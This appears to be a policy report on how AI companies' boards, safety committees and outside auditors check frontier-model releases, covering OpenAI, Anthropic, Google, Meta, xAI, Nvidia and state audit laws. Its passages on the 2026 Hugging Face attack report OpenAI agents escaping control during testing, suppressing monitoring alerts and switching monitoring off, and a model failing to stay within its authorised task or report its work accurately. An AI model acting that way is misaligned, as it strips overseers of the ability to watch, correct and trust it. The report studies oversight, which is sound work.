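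The part of the Boeing settlement most useful to an AI company is probably the ombudsperson, who for five years would handle complaints from the Boeing engineers working on the FAA's behalf. Lieff Cabraser notes that the ombudsperson reports to Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, who is part of management. But the settlement agreement, as quoted by the Ombuds Blog (2021), gives the ombudsperson a private meeting with the board's Aerospace Safety Committee at least once a year. The ombudsperson can also go directly to the committee at any time if managers are not dealing with a problem.

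These changes did not fix Boeing quickly. In January 2024, a MAX lost a panel in mid-air, less than two years after a judge approved the settlement and more than four years after the board set up its safety committee in 2019.

### How managers and owners can weaken a committee

Blue Bell's directors knew only what managers told them. Directors are part-time, and a committee that meets for two hours every quarter has only eight hours of meetings a year. If managers write all the papers, they can bury an unwelcome result on page 90 without lying. The committee can protect itself by setting managers a deadline for reporting serious incidents, and by asking to see the originals of a few test results or incident logs chosen at random.

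Directors who do not understand AI safety may not notice what is missing from management's reports. Agrawal and Chadha's findings suggest that an expert on the board helps, but relying on only one is risky because the other directors may defer to the expert on every technical question. A committee could instead hire its own technical staff, or pay an outside evaluator to explain the evaluation results to it without managers present.

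Shareholders can usually remove directors by majority vote, with or without a reason. Some companies give founders shares with extra votes. A founder who owns 10% of the shares, with ten votes each, has about 53% of the votes if all other shares carry one. A committee at that company can block a release only as long as the founder tolerates it. Fixed terms and a rule that directors can lose their seats only for misconduct would help, if the founder could not rewrite the rule.

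A chief executive can put pressure on directors even without a majority of the votes. In 2016 Blue Bell's board voted to separate the roles of chair and chief executive, both held by Paul Kruse, whose family had run the company for generations. Kruse threatened to resign as chief executive, and the board reversed its decision in a second vote, with only two directors opposed. The power to dismiss a chief executive is a weak check if the directors think the company cannot do without him, so a board should always have a possible successor in mind.

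One of those two directors was W. J. Rankin, Blue Bell's former finance chief. The lower court had treated his vote as evidence that he was independent of the Kruse family. Strine disagreed, because the family had given Rankin his career and led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him. Rankin might vote against a friend on a question of governance and still be unable to judge fairly whether the company should sue that friend. Similarly, a director who challenges an AI company's managers over pay may be unwilling to block the product the company's future depends on.

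Even a director with none of these problems owes a duty to the company and its shareholders, and only indirectly to the public. Suppose a company worth $100 billion expects to earn $2 billion from a model that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The shareholders can lose no more than the value of the company, so their expected loss is $1 billion and the release looks profitable, even though the expected damage to everyone is $5 billion. Directors can legally decline to release such a model, because courts rarely second-guess an honest business decision and a board can reasonably take a long view of the company's interests. But people outside the company have no general right to sue directors for choosing profit.

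Delaware also allows public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This gives directors a stronger legal basis for choosing caution, but only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance.

### A checklist for any company

A committee is a stronger check on management if managers need its consent to release a model than if they can release the model unless the committee objects. Needing consent gives managers a reason to deliver the evidence early, whereas with only a right to object, a late report or a cancelled meeting favours release. The committee's power should also cover the company's internal use of a model and the withdrawal of a model already on sale.

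| Item | What to ask | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Do people other than the chief executive and the largest shareholder choose the members? Do the independence tests cover shares, grants and ties to investors? | The company says only that its directors meet stock-exchange rules |
| Removal | Can a member who blocks a release keep the seat until the term ends? | One shareholder can replace the committee at any time |
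| Expertise | Can at least two members question a technical report without help from managers? | All the technical advice comes from the team that built the model |
| Information | Must certain incidents and test results reach the committee by a deadline? Does it meet auditors and staff in private? | Managers decide what counts as important |
| Budget | Can the committee hire and pay the external auditor, lawyers and technical staff without asking managers? | The executive responsible for the product approves the spending |
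| Power to stop a release | Does a release need the committee's consent, and can the committee order a model's withdrawal? | The committee can only advise |
| Public reporting | Does the committee publish its charter, how often it met, and each time managers or the full board overruled it? | The company announces that the committee exists and says nothing more |

Strength on one item doesn't make up for weakness on another, so counting the good answers would be misleading. A committee with a large budget and a firm veto will still approve a dangerous model if nobody tells it that the model failed a safety test. An outsider can check appointment, removal and formal powers in the charter and by-laws, if the company publishes them. It is harder for an outsider to check what information the committee receives, but the external auditor could help by comparing a sample of serious incidents in the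 company's logs with the papers the committee received.

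## Do the AI companies' boards meet that test?

The six companies that signed the White House accord give their directors different powers over management. OpenAI has a board committee that can halt the release of a model, and Anthropic has a trust that can elect most of its directors. Founders hold most of the shareholder votes at Google, Meta and xAI, while Nvidia has an ordinary board and no controlling shareholder. OpenAI's board has faced the hardest test so far. It dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back within a week.

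### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, whose board later also controlled a commercial subsidiary. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, alleging he had not been consistently candid with the directors. He returned five days later, and several directors who had opposed him left, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025).

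OpenAI's board formally had most of the powers on the checklist. No shareholder could remove the directors, and four of the six were enough to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. But after they did so, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The directors had no permanent successor ready and would not explain publicly what Altman had done wrong.

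OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. In March 2024, OpenAI said the firm had concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, led to Altman's removal, and that his conduct had not required it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes several times.

Blocking one dangerous model would threaten far fewer jobs and fortunes than removing Altman did, so directors might find it easier to keep to their decision. But staff and investors together forced the board to reverse a decision it had the legal right to make, and a committee that blocked an important release could face the same pressure from both groups.

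### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling much more capable AI, left the company. The consumer group Public Citizen recounts that Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded their team and on 28 May announced a board safety committee.

Altman was one of the committee's four directors, so he would have been reviewing his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. OpenAI said that the committee and the full board could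 delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

The committee does well on expertise. Kolter has published research on tricking models into ignoring their safety training, so he can question a technical report without help from managers. Its members' business ties are more awkward. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which sells security testing to AI developers. D'Angelo's company, Quora, gives subscribers to its Poe app access to OpenAI's models, so it gains when OpenAI releases a good one. Neither tie proves bias, and D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. But OpenAI should at least publish how much business it does with directors' companies and say when a director stands aside from a decision.

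Critics have also complained about executives' ties to suppliers. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to look into a contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras. Such deals can affect safety if an executive with a stake in a supplier also has a say in how fast OpenAI trains its models.

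### What two attorneys general required

OpenAI's investors wanted a more conventional company. The terms of a $40 billion funding round in March 2025 let the lead investor, SoftBank, reduce its investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year, the Los Angeles Times reports. OpenAI first considered a plan for the nonprofit to own part of the business but no longer control it. More than 50 organisations petitioned Bonta to intervene. In a letter to his office that May, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit would keep control and the business would become a public benefit corporation with the same mission.

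The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the restructuring in October 2025, with conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business, OpenAI Group, and can remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the release is within the company's own risk thresholds. As the committee's chair, Kolter may not join OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend its meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.

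The duty to consider only the mission is stronger than anything Delaware law requires of an ordinary board. Under it, directors cannot cite shareholders' profits as a legal excuse for releasing a dangerous model. But they still have to interpret the mission. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the future will be safer if many people have access to powerful AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). They compared AI safety to road safety, which improved through better roads and seat-belt laws while people kept driving. A director who accepted that argument could approve a risky release in good conscience.

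The two boards were also barely separate. When the attorneys general agreed to the plan, Kolter was the only member of the committee who did not also sit on the board of the business. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, said that the committee needed more independence to work well and that he hoped for a body without "any pull toward profits", LAist reports. The Foundation also has a financial interest in the business. It owned about 26% of it, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, so a delay that lowered the company's value by 5% would have cost the Foundation $6.5 billion it could have spent on charity.

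*What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, an analysis of the May letter, objected that the nonprofit was turning from an active manager into a shareholder that could only hire and fire, and noted that no Delaware public benefit corporation had ever been held liable for failing to pursue its mission. The October conditions answer part of this objection, because they give the committee direct power over releases and give two states an agreement they can try to enforce. Public Citizen has called the nonprofit a "rubber stamp" for the business.

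Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had made certain changes. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Confidential discussion is reasonable, but OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee delays each year without revealing what anybody said.

### The committee's part in the events of 2026

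Members of Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against the restructuring, saw it as a major loss for the public but considered the committee's role critical. They said the committee's power to halt releases "supposedly" amounted to a right of approval over the business, and called the Hugging Face attack the arrangement's most significant test.

A veto over releases could not have prevented the attack, because it came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, at least one of which it had not released. The committee's remit also covers "model development", which gave it grounds to ask how OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents. But a right to review the test environment is weaker than requiring managers to get the committee's consent before they run a dangerous test. As far as the published accounts of the attack show, OpenAI has not said whether the committee had looked at the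 environment before July.

In September OpenAI shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The report does not mention the board committee. Managers may have stopped the release before the directors had to, as would normally happen in a healthy company, or the committee may have privately insisted on stopping it. The committee's part, if any, in the training pauses that OpenAI announced in August and September is equally unclear.

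The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes give up a launch for safety. It shows little about the committee, whose veto matters when managers want to launch.

### California sues the Foundation as well as the business

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta, who had negotiated the conditions a year earlier, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the Hugging Face attack to "an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. Its introduction does not discuss the Safety and Security Committee.

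These allegations matter for the committee because directors who depend on managers for information cannot learn what the managers have missed. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In early October it also reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of these incidents reached the committee, or how quickly. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the committee's minutes could show this, and they should be easier to obtain because the Foundation is a defendant.

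The state has sued under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not directly for breach of the 2025 agreement. It wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count far more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement separately, but the court-ordered changes would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

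In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what its models did. OpenAI did let outsiders investigate and publish their findings, but Bonta's office complains that the company answered its subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

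### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its main safeguard is how its directors are chosen. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first and a majority within four years. The directors it has chosen include Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix. Other investors elect a director of their own.

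Trustees serve one-year terms and vote on their own successors, so neither Anthropic's founders nor a large investor can replace a trustee whose choice of director they regret. This handles the problem of who appoints directors better than any stock exchange's independence rules, which let shareholders with a stake in every release choose them.

A large enough majority of shareholders can still change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defends this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement, and says that the required majority rises as the Trust gains power. Its 2023 announcement did not give the percentages, which determine how many votes are needed to block a change. If the threshold were 90%, shareholders with just over 10% of the votes could protect the Trust, while at 70% they would need more than 30%. Selling shares on a stock market makes a very large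 majority harder to assemble, since many small shareholders don't vote, but it also brings in owners with no particular attachment to the Trust.

The Trust elects directors but does not approve models. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards the company would need for increasingly dangerous models, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether to proceed. They had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Trust before going ahead. The officer also had to tell the board regularly about substantial breaches of the policy.

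That gave the directors the information in time to object, but managers did not need their consent. The officer in 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so he and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, were both judging models on which much of their wealth depended. Amodei also sits on the board that received their reports. A committee of Trust-elected directors would be a natural choice for the accord, provided managers needed its approval to release a model.

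### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has shares with different voting rights, so its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a little over half of the votes as of 2025 while owning a much smaller part of the company. When Google went public in 2004, they argued that the share structure would let it take risks and think long-term without pressure from investors who wanted quick profits. The argument has some force for safety, because a founder who cannot lose his job can hold back a product that other shareholders want. But whether he does so is entirely his choice, and independent directors cannot make him do it.

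Alphabet's audit and compliance committee reviews the company's main risks. In 2024 a group of shareholders proposed adding AI explicitly to the committee's charter. The board opposed the proposal, saying that it and its committees already oversaw AI, and shareholders voted the proposal down. Boeing's audit committee had a similarly broad remit and did not regularly discuss aircraft safety. A sentence in the charter requiring regular reports on frontier models would have placed very little burden on Alphabet.

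Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure so that Google would not have sole control of very powerful AI, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of its shares. In 2019, shareholders voted on a proposal to replace him as chair with an independent one. According to press calculations, about two thirds of the votes from outside investors were in favour, but Zuckerberg's own votes defeated it. Meta has an audit and risk oversight committee of independent directors, but Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the board, so he could replace any director who blocked a model.

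A government can also limit a founder's power over one subject, as it did at Meta. In a 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook, as Meta was then called, agreed to create an independent privacy committee of its board. An independent nominating committee would choose the members, and the commission said that only a supermajority of the board could dismiss them. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left the company's financial incentives unchanged. His objection was fair, because a committee can check whether a company keeps its promises without changing what the company sells. But a safety committee at Meta would need the same protection against dismissal that Meta has already accepted for its privacy committee.

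xAI no longer has a board of its own that matters for the accord, because it is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. CNA lists SpaceX, not xAI, among the companies that met administration officials on 3 December. Before the merger, Musk held close to 80% of SpaceX's votes. In 2024 he wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, his car company, before building it into a leader in AI. That, he said, would make him influential but still allow others to overturn his decisions. By that standard, he has far too much control of SpaceX.

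Personal ties make independence harder to find on SpaceX's board. Antonio Gracias, an investor who has sat on it, was also a Tesla director when Tesla gave Musk a huge pay award in 2018. In 2024 a Delaware judge, Kathaleen McCormick, found that Gracias was not independent of Musk, citing their friendship and the fortune Gracias had made from Musk's companies. The state's supreme court restored the award in December 2025, ruling that cancelling it was the wrong remedy. SpaceX also moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's rulings on directors' duty to watch for danger do not bind its board. A 2025 Texas law also lets large companies bar suits by shareholders with less than 3% of the shares.

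xAI has also given up a commitment that Anthropic and OpenAI still have. The Los Angeles Times described it as a public benefit corporation in April 2025, but CNBC found later that year that it had dropped that status by May 2024.

### Nvidia's directors and their shares

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and CEO, owns less than 4% of the company, and each share carries one vote. Other shareholders could outvote him, so a board committee there would not depend on his goodwill the way one at Meta depends on Zuckerberg's. Nvidia's audit committee already oversees cybersecurity.

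Nvidia's problem is closer to the one that stock-exchange rules ignore, which is directors' large shareholdings. Tench Coxe and Mark Stevens, two long-serving directors whom Nvidia counted as independent in 2025, each held shares worth billions of dollars. Nvidia also sells chips to other developers and has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anything that slowed the training of large models across the industry would hurt its sales, even if the committee was judging only Nvidia's own models.

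Nvidia publishes many of its models for anyone to download, and Meta has done the same with some of its own. The power to withdraw a model is of little use once people have copies, so to be a real check, a committee at either company would have to approve such a release in advance.

### The committees due by 31 January 2027

The table applies the most important items on the checklist to the six companies. The voting shares and policies are the latest ones described above, and some date from 2025.

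| Company | Who can change the directors | Body closest to the accord's committee | Power over a release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation | Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt it | Does not disclose whether it has used its power |
| Anthropic | The Trust, for a majority of seats once fully in force | The full board, with reports also going to the Trust | Can overrule managers, who do not need its consent | Founders make the first decision and one sits on the board |
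| Google | Page and Brin together | Audit and compliance committee | General oversight of risk | Founders can replace its members |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Audit and risk oversight committee | General oversight of risk | Founder can replace its members |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk | Unclear | Unclear | Founder control and personal ties |
| Nvidia | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Audit committee | General oversight of risk | Directors' large shareholdings |

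The White House statement of 3 December, as CNA quotes it, names no committee or committee member at any of the companies. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form. OpenAI, which already has a safety committee, could fairly say so. The listed companies could give the work to their audit committees. They must publish those committees' charters and how often they meet, which is more than OpenAI discloses about its safety committee. But companies choose audit committee members largely for their knowledge of accounts, so each committee would need new members or its own technical staff.

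The committees also don't have to meet until a month after the deadline for hiring external auditors. Unless a company already has a suitable committee and involves it early, managers will choose the auditor, negotiate its access and agree on its fee. At its first meeting, the committee could still ask to see the contract and take over the power to renew or end it.

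## What do governments require of AI auditors?

The White House accord lets each company decide who audits it and on what terms, but a few governments have begun to set rules. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California has passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, AB 1405 and SB 813, but neither requires developers to have an audit. New York legislators considered an audit requirement and dropped it. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls for developers to bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions.

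| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit or evaluation | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Nobody, but the rules apply to any audit of controls needed to comply with state law | Nobody | Companies that sign the code, for their most capable models |
| Who may do it | A third party with demonstrated competence | Auditors on a state register, from 2029 | The state will designate "independent verification organisations" | Evaluators with the right skills, security and confidentiality terms |
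| Conflicts of interest | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest likely to impair independence; no self-review; a 12-month gap for some former staff | No dependence on the company or control by it | No set limits on fees, shares or former jobs |
| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary" | No right to access, but the report must list gaps | No right to access | Adequate access to the model, information and time |
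| Who gets the report | The public and two state bodies, after redaction | The company | Not specified | The EU's AI Office |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | The auditor can lose its registration | The organisation can lose its designation | Fines under the EU's AI Act |

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois became the first state to require AI safety audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied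 and assesses its internal controls, including whether it has given the senior staff in charge enough authority.

The framework has to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. But the developer decides what to promise on each, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass its audit, much as it could under the accord. The Act is still a clear improvement, because the framework is public and a developer that violates it is breaking the law, so an auditor's finding that it did so can lead to a fine.

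Under the Act's rule on conflicts of interest, the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act does not define that phrase, which clearly covers shares but may not cover a business alliance like the one between Accenture and Anthropic. The Act has no cooling-off period and no express ban on self-review, so a firm that designed a developer's monitoring might be able to audit it. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which for accountants include independence rules, but a court might have to decide how many of those rules apply to AI. The audit report only has to list any conflicts that individual auditors have.

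Auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. A developer may also require auditors to read documents on its premises, and may forbid them to take notes or keep copies. Those limits make leaks less likely, but they would also make the audit hard to inspect. PCAOB inspectors judge a financial audit largely from the auditor's files, and an AI auditor who could not keep notes or copies would have few files to show an inspector.

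Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect things like trade secrets and security, and must explain them as far as it safely can. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted copies, because the Act exempts any in their possession from public records requests. An explicit right would have been better. Without one, the developer can remove the evidence behind an unwelcome finding before officials see the report, if it can describe that evidence as a trade secret.

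Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a moderate audit costs. The maximum for later violations is $3 million, which is 0.03% of a year's revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. A developer is unlikely to skip the audit to save money, since everyone would notice. Fines this small are more likely to fail as a deterrent when a developer would have to delay a valuable model to comply with its framework.

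### California's register

From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit in California must register with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it assesses controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. SB 53, a 2025 California law, already requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks. An auditor who checked the controls in those frameworks for the White House accord, or for Illinois, might therefore have to follow California's rules as well.

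These rules are the most detailed in the table, and they address several of the problems that contributed to Arthur Andersen's collapse. A registered auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not evaluate a system that it materially designed, developed or operated for the client. It also may not assign anyone to the audit who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

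People working on an audit also may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have extended this ban for 12 months after the audit. Without that extension, an assessor can finish a lenient report and start discussing a job with the developer within days. The 12-month ban would have discouraged some experts from auditing, which is a serious drawback when there are so few, but a ban of perhaps three or six months could have covered the riskiest period.

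Licensed accountants don't have to meet the Act's independence standards if they comply with their profession's. Those professional standards already include strict rules on shareholdings and self-review, so they are not necessarily weaker, but two firms could audit the same developer under different rules. When an accountant breaks the law, the state's accountancy board investigates, and the Act doesn't require that board to know anything about AI.

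The state does not test auditors before it registers them. It publishes each auditor's certifications and methods, and a description of up to 500 words, with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Anyone can report misconduct to the state. The auditor must tell its client about any material gaps in the access or evidence it had, but the Act does not require anyone to publish the auditor's report. The register would be a much stronger check if an inspector could re-examine a sample of audits, as in finance.

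### Designated verifiers

SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1405, goes further in judging auditors' competence. By 2028 the state must set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The state must also decide how to suspend or remove them for offences such as conflicts of interest or misleading reports. They may charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the result, and must report changes in their funding every year.

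The bill does not require developers to use an auditor. An early version encouraged them to by making certification a defence against some lawsuits over harm. In the final version, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not settle it. This is fairer to victims, because a certificate is weak evidence about a model that has changed after being certified. But it gives developers less reason to pay for a demanding audit.

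The state must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups provide knowledge the state lacks, but the state makes the final decision, which it would not do under the industry's own planned standards body.

California's SB 813 says a verifier should have no "operational" dependence on the company it assesses. Whoever writes the criteria will have to decide whether free computing power counts as dependence. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI gave it free. Counting such credits as dependence could disqualify any nonprofit that can't afford to buy them, but allowing them would let developers decide how thorough an investigation could be. California could require verifiers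 to disclose the credits and developers to commit to a fixed amount before the work begins.

### New York and the EU's exceptions

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The original bill required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on transparency, incident reports and violations, but none on audits.

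The Act applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, not to companies that build products on other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a new model. Large developers must also file a statement with a state office at least every two years, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. These documents will give officials and the public more information than they have now, but for most of it they will have to rely on the developer's own account.

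The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show they meet those duties by following the code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois.

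The code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate such a model, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience testing models, and they must have security measures and agree to protect confidential information. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and answers without permission, which helps keep private tests out of the next model's training.

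A signatory can go without outside evaluators in two cases. One is when the new model is at least as safe, on a given risk, as a model that has already been through the process. The developer makes that comparison itself, so a series of small upgrades could add up to a large change without an outside test. The other is when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. Developers can influence that result, because serious evaluators may refuse if the pay is poor or the contract limits what they can publish. The developer must justify the omission to the AI Office, which should ask to see the terms the developer offered.

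The code also requires developers to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to models already on the market. Developers must not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules on responsible testing. No American law in the table gives evaluators similar protection.

### Can employees talk to the auditor?

Illinois forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the Act. Employees must have reasonable cause for concern and can report to the attorney general, the state's emergency agency, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include the auditor that the Act requires the company to hire. An engineer who told the auditor about ignored alerts would have to rely on another law for protection, if one applied, or also report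 the alerts to the state.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds training software and notices something alarming may not qualify, and a contractor may not either. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and show its reports every quarter to directors, except any director accused in a report. These reports would give the accord's board committee some information that managers might otherwise withhold.

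California's SB 53 has similar protections, which took effect in January 2026 and also do not name outside evaluators. Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on internal risk reports and whistleblowers, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The final version of New York's RAISE Act has no protections for workers who raise AI safety concerns. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes such protections, but MultiState reports that an amendment removed them. New York's general labour law does protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

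The EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go public. It is doubtful how much this would help somebody working for an American developer in San Francisco.

None of these laws would clearly have protected Tomek Korbak for discussing OpenAI's agents with METR, because they cover accusations, not ordinary conversations. Illinois could fix much of this by adding auditors to its list of who can receive protected reports and by covering honest answers to an auditor's questions. California's AB 1405 already protects an audit firm's employees if they report that the firm broke the rules, so they have a clearer right to report their employer than a developer's employees have to talk to an auditor.

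### Bills in Congress

Tam reports that several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require independent audits, incident reports or tests before release, and that none has become law. DLA Piper mentions one of them, the "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft released by two legislators from different parties. The FRONTIER Act has a provision on independent verification organisations, the kind of body that California will designate under SB 813. It is important whether any such provision requires developers to use these organisations, because California could designate excellent verifiers that no frontier developer hires.

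The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the government test advanced models through a programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. After three days, the fine would exceed the Illinois maximum for a repeated violation. A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give AI workers a federal remedy against retaliation.

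The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. A federal law could replace the state ones. Illinois lets developers comply with a designated federal law instead of the state's if the federal audit and incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to its own, but Congress could also override the states with weaker rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

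### When a broken promise becomes deception

A voluntary promise can have legal force in the United States once a company makes it publicly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which it defines as statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. For example, joining Privacy Shield, a US–EU programme for protecting personal data, was voluntary, but the FTC brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part or broke the programme's rules.

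The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the White House accord could work in the same way and gives the government enough "teeth" to punish companies that break their word. It also warns that officials would have wide discretion, because nobody has defined "robust" controls or said what sanctions a company might face.

The FTC would find some of the accord's promises much easier to enforce than others. It could establish whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December, but whether the company's controls are robust is largely a matter of opinion. A company that advertised an "independent" audit by a firm that had designed the controls might well be misleading its customers, so an FTC case could end up defining independence, which the accord does not do. A company could reduce the risk of an FTC case by promising less, or by announcing a change of policy before it stops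 keeping a promise.

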